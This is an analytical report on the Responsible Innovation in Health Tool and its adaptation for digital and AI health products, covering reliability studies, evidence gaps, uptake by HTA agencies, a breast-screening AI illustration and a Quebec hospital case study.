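Silva and colleagues acknowledge several reasons for caution. Gwet's coefficient tends to give higher values than its alternatives. They preferred it because the better-known Cohen's kappa can be misleadingly low when most items get the same grade, as they did here for health relevance. They did not choose the raters or the innovations at random, and the raters knew the framework unusually well. Each rater also knew more about the innovations they had researched themselves.

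Another limit is that both raters graded from the same excerpts in a shared spreadsheet, so the study tested whether they would judge the same evidence alike. Two teams working separately would also have to find the evidence, and they might find different evidence. The results are encouraging for trained assessors who work from a common file, but they are much weaker evidence that a hospital and an investor would agree if they scored the same product independently.

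### The shortage of good evidence

Sixteen of the 25 assessments did not meet the threshold for source quality, and three had information on too few attributes, so at most nine scores met both conditions. Under Silva and colleagues' rule, the other scores should not inform a decision.

Information on eco-responsibility was available for only 44% of the innovations. Because the average leaves out anything without a grade, an innovation can have a valid score without any environmental evidence. The missing grade probably raises the scores of such innovations, since those graded on eco-responsibility averaged 3.0 on it, against 3.7 for the overall score.

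ELSIs and inclusiveness also drew low marks, mostly Cs. Silva and colleagues take this as a sign that innovators face obstacles in mitigating ethical issues and involving a suitable range of people. Poor record-keeping may be another reason for the low inclusiveness marks. The high marks elsewhere are less informative, because the team picked most of the innovations in the sample for their responsible features.

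Six innovations reached the highest band, thirteen the second and six the third. The more conventional products scored lower, which suggests that the tool can separate them from the rest. The lowest score was the defibrillator's 2.3, and no innovation fell into the lowest band, so the bottom of the scale remains untested.

### Agreement is not prediction

Two raters can agree closely on a score that has little to do with what happens after people start using a product. To show that the score predicts good outcomes, researchers would have to follow high- and low-scoring innovations and compare their effects on access, spending, staff workloads or pollution. Neither the Delphi study nor the reliability study did this, so Silva and colleagues' claim that innovations with RIH features are "by design more likely" to produce social, economic and environmental value is a plausible hypothesis.

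Later work by the team relies on the same two studies. *A Comprehensive, Valid, and Reliable Tool to Assess the Degree of Responsibility* (2023), which adapts the RIH Tool to digital products, describes the original as conceptually valid and reliable. Both words are fair in their technical sense, but a reader could easily take "valid" to mean that the score predicts results. *What entrepreneurial skillsets support responsible value creation in health and social care* compares the scores of 16 Canadian and Brazilian organizations with the skills their entrepreneurs described in interviews. The study uses the score as its measure of responsibility, so it cannot test whether the score is right.

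### Can a checklist make innovation more responsible?

Some scholars doubt that toolkits are a good way to promote responsibility. They argue that checklists turn ethics into fixed rules, discourage further thought and let companies look responsible without changing much, a practice critics call "ethics washing". The RRI Tools repository, a large European collection, gives these doubts some support. Of 127 ethics tools found there in 2021 and 2022, 77 did not define the framework behind words such as "ethics" and "responsibility", and only three were for use after a product had reached its users. The collection also includes the RIH Tool, as a PDF checklist.

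The complaint about definitions does not apply to RIH, because Lehoux and colleagues explain at length what they value and why. A developer also cannot tick the boxes alone, because two researchers have to weigh the evidence together. The worry about what happens after launch is more justified. Silva and colleagues accept that a score describes an innovation at one moment and may change as the product, the company or the available information changes. A company could keep quoting an old score, or quote the band and leave out the D ratings.

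In a 2020 paper, Lehoux, Rivard, Silva and Rocha de Oliveira discussed the need for such tools to "reconcile formative and summative ends". A formative tool helps people improve something while they are working on it, and a summative tool judges the result. According to Fondazione Bassetti, the paper examines how the two can complement each other. The RIH Tool can serve both ends. Silva and colleagues say that assessors cannot calculate a score where no sources exist, but developers can still use the scales as advice. For example, developers can learn from the eco-responsibility scale to look for improvements at more than one stage of a product's life.

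The formative use is easier to defend on present evidence, because a developer who uses the attributes as prompts does not need a precise score. An investor who uses scores to choose between two companies does need precision, often before good sources exist. Once funding depends on the score, companies will also have a reason to do whatever raises it. That could lead them to consult more patients, which would be welcome, or merely to write better reports about consultation.

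### The proposal to HTA agencies

In 2025, Lehoux and colleagues suggested three ways for HTA agencies to use RIH. Agencies that already weigh several kinds of value could add some RIH attributes to their evaluations. Agencies that focus on clinical benefits and costs could use the attributes to decide which topics to take up. Agencies that produce early assessments, surveys of coming technologies or broad reports could use the framework to guide their literature searches.

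They also matched the attributes to four problems that health systems face:

- **Equitable access:** health relevance and health inequalities
- **Workforce:** inclusiveness, level and intensity of care, and frugality
- **Policy trade-offs:** ELSIs, responsiveness and business model
- **Environment:** eco-responsibility

An agency that followed this advice would use the attributes mainly as questions and would not need the overall score, which would avoid most of the problems with averaging and missing data. This approach also suits agencies that have their own methods for appraising value and staff to find the evidence.

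Lehoux and colleagues reported three changes at INESSS, the Quebec agency. Its strategic plan for 2024 to 2028 gives prominence to the problem of unnecessary care that harms the environment, such as tests patients do not need. Cutting such care could reduce waste, workload and emissions. INESSS also drew on RIH to strengthen its early assessments, and worked with the health ministry's innovation office, hospitals and others on a plain-language lexicon and a practical guide to appraising value. Finally, it began to rethink how it shares work with university research centers.

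The authors were describing their own agency and reported plans and activities without measuring their effects. It is also hard to tell how much RIH itself contributed, because INESSS had already declared its support for responsible innovation in a 2021 statement of principles, two years before Lehoux became its Scientific Vice-President. INESSS's *Cadre d'appréciation de la valeur des interventions en santé* (2026), which sets out the criteria for its evaluations, builds on that statement. In its July 2026 announcement, the agency said that the framework supports responsible innovation but did not mention the RIH Tool or its scores.

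## How does the framework judge AI health technologies, and has it been used on them?

The RIH Tool can grade any kind of health innovation, but it did not specifically address problems that come with software, such as how a company manages patients' data. In 2023, Lehoux's team published an adaptation, the Responsible DAI Solutions Assessment Tool (DAI Tool). A "DAI solution" is a digital health product with or without AI. The team covered both because AI depends entirely on digital infrastructure.

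### What earlier tools left out

Before changing the RIH Tool, the team reviewed existing checklists and guides. For *Tools to foster responsibility in digital solutions that operate with or without artificial intelligence* (2023), Lehoux, Rivard and colleagues searched nine databases for practical tools published from 2015 to 2021. They found 56, 19 specific to health and 37 generic.

Together, the tools promoted 40 principles, but 21 of these were each missing from at least half of the tools. The health tools were narrower than the generic ones. Only ten of the 56 tools (17.9%) relied on a formal method, such as workshops or consultations, and none reported how anyone had checked its quality.

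The review's abstract reports that the frequency of the principles ranged from 0% for environmental sustainability to 83.8% for transparency. A follow-up paper, *Thematic analysis of tools for health innovators and organisation leaders* (Rivard, Lehoux and colleagues, 2023), found environmental guidance in 11 of the 56 tools, all of them generic, so the 0% almost certainly refers to the 19 health tools. The 83.8% appears to refer to the 37 generic tools, since 31 out of 37 gives that figure and no whole number out of 56 does.

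Even the 11 tools offered little guidance beyond saving energy and reducing waste, and none covered the hardware from the mining of rare minerals to disposal. Only four included guidance for executives on helping their staff develop greener products. The French industry association Syntec numérique made one of the more concrete recommendations, which was to measure energy, emissions, water and electronic waste at least every two years.

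Digital health needs data centers, devices and mined metals, and produces electronic waste. *A Comprehensive, Valid, and Reliable Tool to Assess the Degree of Responsibility*, the paper that introduced the DAI Tool, cites research showing that the carbon footprint of digital services as a whole grows by 8% a year. Yet very few researchers who study the carbon footprint of health care include digital products, as Rivard and colleagues point out.

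### What the DAI Tool adds

Four researchers, one of them an expert in AI ethics, independently sorted the 40 principles. They placed some under existing attributes; consent to data use, for example, went under ELSIs. They combined others, such as fairness and antidiscrimination, and created new attributes for the rest. The finished tool has 4 premises, 5 screening criteria and 14 attributes.

Under the team's premises, responsibility depends on where people use the product and means aiming for collective benefits. Digital products affect the determinants of health, so poor internet access or weak digital skills can harm people's health. A digital product should also tangibly improve on what people already do.

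Seven of the 14 attributes come from the original nine. The team split each of the other two, frugality and eco-responsibility, into one attribute for software and one for hardware, and added three new ones: human agency, care-centric interoperability and data governance. The table shows what assessors look for in the five attributes specific to digital products.

| Attribute | Question | Features that earn a high mark |
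|---|---|---|
| Human agency | Do patients and clinicians stay in control? | Help to understand the product's output, someone to discuss it with, freedom to override it, and a way to appeal |
| Care-centric interoperability | Does it work smoothly and securely across care settings? | Fits how users manage data, runs on systems they have, lets data follow the patient, and can evolve securely |
| Data governance | Does the organization control its data from collection to destruction? | An accountable officer or committee, staff training, recognized standards or indicators, and auditable reporting |
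| Software frugality | Does the software give more value with fewer resources? | Affordable, limited to core functions that most people can use, and suited to local digital capacity |
| Programming and software eco-responsibility | Does it limit the harm from computing? | Energy-saving programming methods, efficient computers, and data centers with net zero emissions or better |

AI that nobody can fully explain can still do well on human agency. The developer can help users by visualizing data and being open about how the system works and what its limits are.

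The data governance features cover a company's arrangements, not their results, so a company with a history of leaks could still get a good grade if it has a data officer and a training program. The features also suit large firms, which can afford a compliance department. A small non-profit may gain marks for its business model but lose marks on data governance.

### Undisclosed risks and hardware

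Assessors do not grade a product that fails the screening. As with the RIH Tool, it must be safe, effective and already available to users. A new criterion, on the disclosure of key risks, requires three things of the organization behind the product:

- It does not sell data about its users.
- It states how it protects privacy, personal data and security.
- If the product uses AI, it explains how it dealt with possible bias in the training data.

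An early draft would have excluded AI that relied on biased data. Under the final version, developers instead disclose their measures against bias. Assessors can check disclosure more easily, but a developer could pass by describing measures that did not work. The evidence comes mainly from the developer's own terms and privacy policies. The team accepts that these are weaker sources, but hopes that developers who put their commitments in writing will be easier to hold to account.

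An assessment includes hardware only if it exists to support the digital product and the product cannot deliver its service without that hardware. This covers a surgical robot's hardware and a finger sensor that records a heart trace through a smartphone, but not the smartphone itself. The rule keeps assessments manageable, though an app that leads thousands of patients to buy newer phones would not be marked down for them.

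The two hardware attributes do not apply to a product without hardware of its own, which leaves 12. If assessors then average the grades as in the RIH Tool, the environment makes up one-twelfth of the score, down from one-ninth originally.

### How the team tested it

In April 2022, the team invited 799 experts to a two-round Delphi survey. Only 26 completed the first round and 14 the second. Of the 26, 16 were in North America and none were from Africa or Latin America. Twenty-one worked in higher education and one worked in a health care facility, although the team designed the tool to support clinicians.

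The experts reached consensus on 22 of 26 items. They did not agree that the criterion on undisclosed risks was applicable, or that the scale for software eco-responsibility was appropriate. They also found one premise and the definition of interoperability unclear. The team revised the tool in response to their comments but did not survey the experts again, so they never approved the final wording of these four items.

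Two team members, Robson Rocha de Oliveira and Lysanne Rivard, then graded 25 products independently. Obvia's *Adapting the Responsible Innovation in Health (RIH) tool* describes an original plan to test the tool on 25 AI applications, but only 13 of the products used AI. These included a system that screens for diabetic eye disease and a wayfinding app for people with cognitive or physical impairments.

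Agreement on the five attributes in the table was high, with coefficients from 0.84 to 0.99. Agreement on human agency was only moderate at first, so the team rewrote the definition and tested it again, and the coefficient rose to 0.96. That was a reasonable way to improve the scale, but two raters who have just discussed their disagreements are likely to agree more the second time. The lowest coefficient, 0.79 (confidence interval 0.44 to 1), was for the disclosure of bias, the only criterion that applies to AI alone. The team published no coefficient for the remaining attributes or the overall score, and relied on the earlier RIH study for the parts it had carried over.

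Start-ups published less about their products than large firms did. Where information was missing, Lehoux adapted text from other developers' websites so that the raters could grade every item. This is acceptable in a test of whether two people interpret the same text the same way, but it means that some of the grades are for partly invented products and should not be read as judgments of the real ones. The test also could not show how often a hospital would find enough information to complete an assessment.

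### An illustration: AI in breast screening

A recent trial shows how much information an assessment needs. The illustration below is not an assessment by Lehoux's team, and it gives no total score.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported the full results of a Swedish randomized trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. ecancer reported in January 2026 that interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

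These findings are good evidence that the software is safe and effective, which satisfies one part of the framework's screening. The lower workload counts in its favor on responsiveness, because the region has a documented shortage of radiologists. It counts less on the level and intensity of care, because a specialist still reads the images. Health relevance depends on the local burden of breast cancer, which assessors would look up elsewhere. To judge its effect on health inequalities, they would need to know whether the software works equally well for different groups of women and whether those groups attend breast screening.

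The other attributes need facts from outside the trial:

- **The developer:** its business model, its prices, and whom it consulted during design
- **Data:** who is accountable for the images, whether the company sells user data, and how it dealt with bias in the training set
- **Use in the clinic:** whether radiologists can override the software, whether women can question a result, and whether it fits the hospital's systems
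- **Energy:** how much computing went into training the software, and which data centers run it

The X-ray machine would probably not count as hardware, since clinics need it for mammograms with or without AI.

### What stood in the way at a Quebec hospital

*To What Extent Can Digital Health Technologies Comply With the Principles of Responsible Innovation?* (Alami, Lehoux and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of whether a hospital could apply RIH principles when it develops, buys and uses digital technology. Between March and July 2021, the researchers interviewed 29 people connected with a large academic hospital in Quebec, including managers, clinicians, lawyers, patients and suppliers. The questions followed the nine original attributes. The interviews took place two years before the DAI Tool appeared, and the researchers did not score any products.

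The hospital had 115 digital projects, 87 of which involved AI. Most of the AI projects (62) were for diagnosing, treating or monitoring patients. Only four of the 87 had become a lasting part of the hospital's work, and 64 were still in development or testing.

Managers said they put clinical need first, but several described projects that began with a supplier. In one case, a company brought a new technology to clinicians, who replied that they already had one and asked what problem the new one would solve. Companies also wanted to work with a famous hospital to make their products look credible. Suppliers mostly sold advanced technology for specialized care, so the hospital had few simpler products to choose from. Many staff also associated frugality with low quality.

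Rules made several of the framework's attributes harder to meet. Quebec did not allow the hospital to pay patients for their advice outside research projects. Staff had found a single mother from a disadvantaged area who was willing to help in return for grocery coupons, but they had to refuse. The patients who did take part tended to be retired, educated or better off. Procurement law also prevented the hospital from favoring suppliers with a social mission. The hospital could give a 10% preference to a greener product if two offers were equal in price and clinical benefit, but this almost never happened.

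Business models also caused problems. An investment fund bought one start-up, which then withdrew its product because the hospital's needs were too specific to be profitable. Another supplier charged the hospital for access to its own data. The DAI Tool's later attributes would detect some of these problems because they assess whether data can move with the patient and whether it is clear who is responsible for controlling it.

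Interviewees generally agreed that the hospital did not consider the environment when it chose digital products. It had no experts who could judge suppliers' claims and no data comparing the environmental impact of digital products with existing care. This is a large gap because, according to a source that Alami and colleagues cite, health data make up about 30% of the world's data.

The study covers one publicly funded hospital during the pandemic and records people's perceptions. One co-author worked in the executive office of the Centre hospitalier de l'Université de Montréal (CHUM), and her department there supported the study. Alami and colleagues looked for themes outside the RIH framework and found none, but the interviews were built around the framework's nine attributes, so they were unlikely to reveal others. The specific accounts of procurement and payment rules are more persuasive,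 because they describe obstacles that a hospital cannot remove by scoring products more carefully.

### Guides from CHUM and INESSS

CHUM has since recommended the RIH Tool. In *Guide pratique*, Metral, Nguyen-Tri and Gauvin (2025) advise teams to use it after prototyping and pilot studies, when deciding whether a digital product, including one with AI, is ready for evaluation in a real care setting. The guide does not report any use of the tool.

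INESSS's guide *Assessing the Value of Digital Technologies in Health and Social Services* (June 2026) borrows from the RIH team's work and overlaps with it, but does not use the RIH attributes, A to D grades or an RIH score. Mailhot and Plamondon organize their criteria under the agency's own five dimensions: population, clinical, organizational, economic and sociocultural. Ethical and environmental considerations apply across all five. They base this structure on INESSS's 2021 statement of principles.

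Two footnotes credit In Fieri, one for the definition of digital technologies and the other for the rule on which components to count in an environmental assessment. In the French version, *L’appréciation de la valeur des technologies numériques en santé et en services sociaux* (January 2026), the footnote on the definition links to In Fieri's page about its two tools.

Other passages in the guide resemble the DAI Tool without crediting it. It separates "material" from "software" eco-responsibility, and its criteria on autonomy include the freedom to override a technology's recommendation without undue pressure. The overlap is unsurprising because Lehoux is the agency's scientific vice-president and Hudson Silva is among the staff who contributed.

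To judge clinical performance, Mailhot and Plamondon ask assessors to examine an algorithm's accuracy, its stability after updates and how often it produces false information, whereas the DAI Tool requires a technology to be safe and effective before it can be assessed. Mailhot and Plamondon also count environmental benefits. In their fictitious example, an AI screening tool based on sound and images uses energy in data centers but avoids travel and the waste from conventional tests.

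### Generative AI

*A Comprehensive, Valid, and Reliable Tool to Assess the Degree of Responsibility* discusses generative AI only briefly. The team advised assessors to keep up with the technology as new applications such as ChatGPT emerge, and to apply the tool rigorously. They also advised repeating an assessment whenever the product or the company changes significantly, which could mean reassessing a frequently updated chatbot several times a year.

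A health chatbot built on another company's model would be even harder to assess. The hospital or start-up offering it could describe its own privacy rules, but information about bias in the training data and the energy used in training would have to come from the model's supplier. One of the guides that Rivard and colleagues reviewed had already warned that companies largely outsource the development of AI models, which complicates accountability.

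There is no sign yet of a published assessment of a generative AI product using the DAI Tool. The journal's page for *A Comprehensive, Valid, and Reliable Tool to Assess the Degree of Responsibility* lists four works that cite it: the hospital study by Alami and colleagues, reviews of digital health entrepreneurship and of ways to evaluate AI tools for clinicians, and a conference paper on leadership. None of their titles suggests such an assessment, but a citation list would not show unpublished assessments by hospitals or companies.
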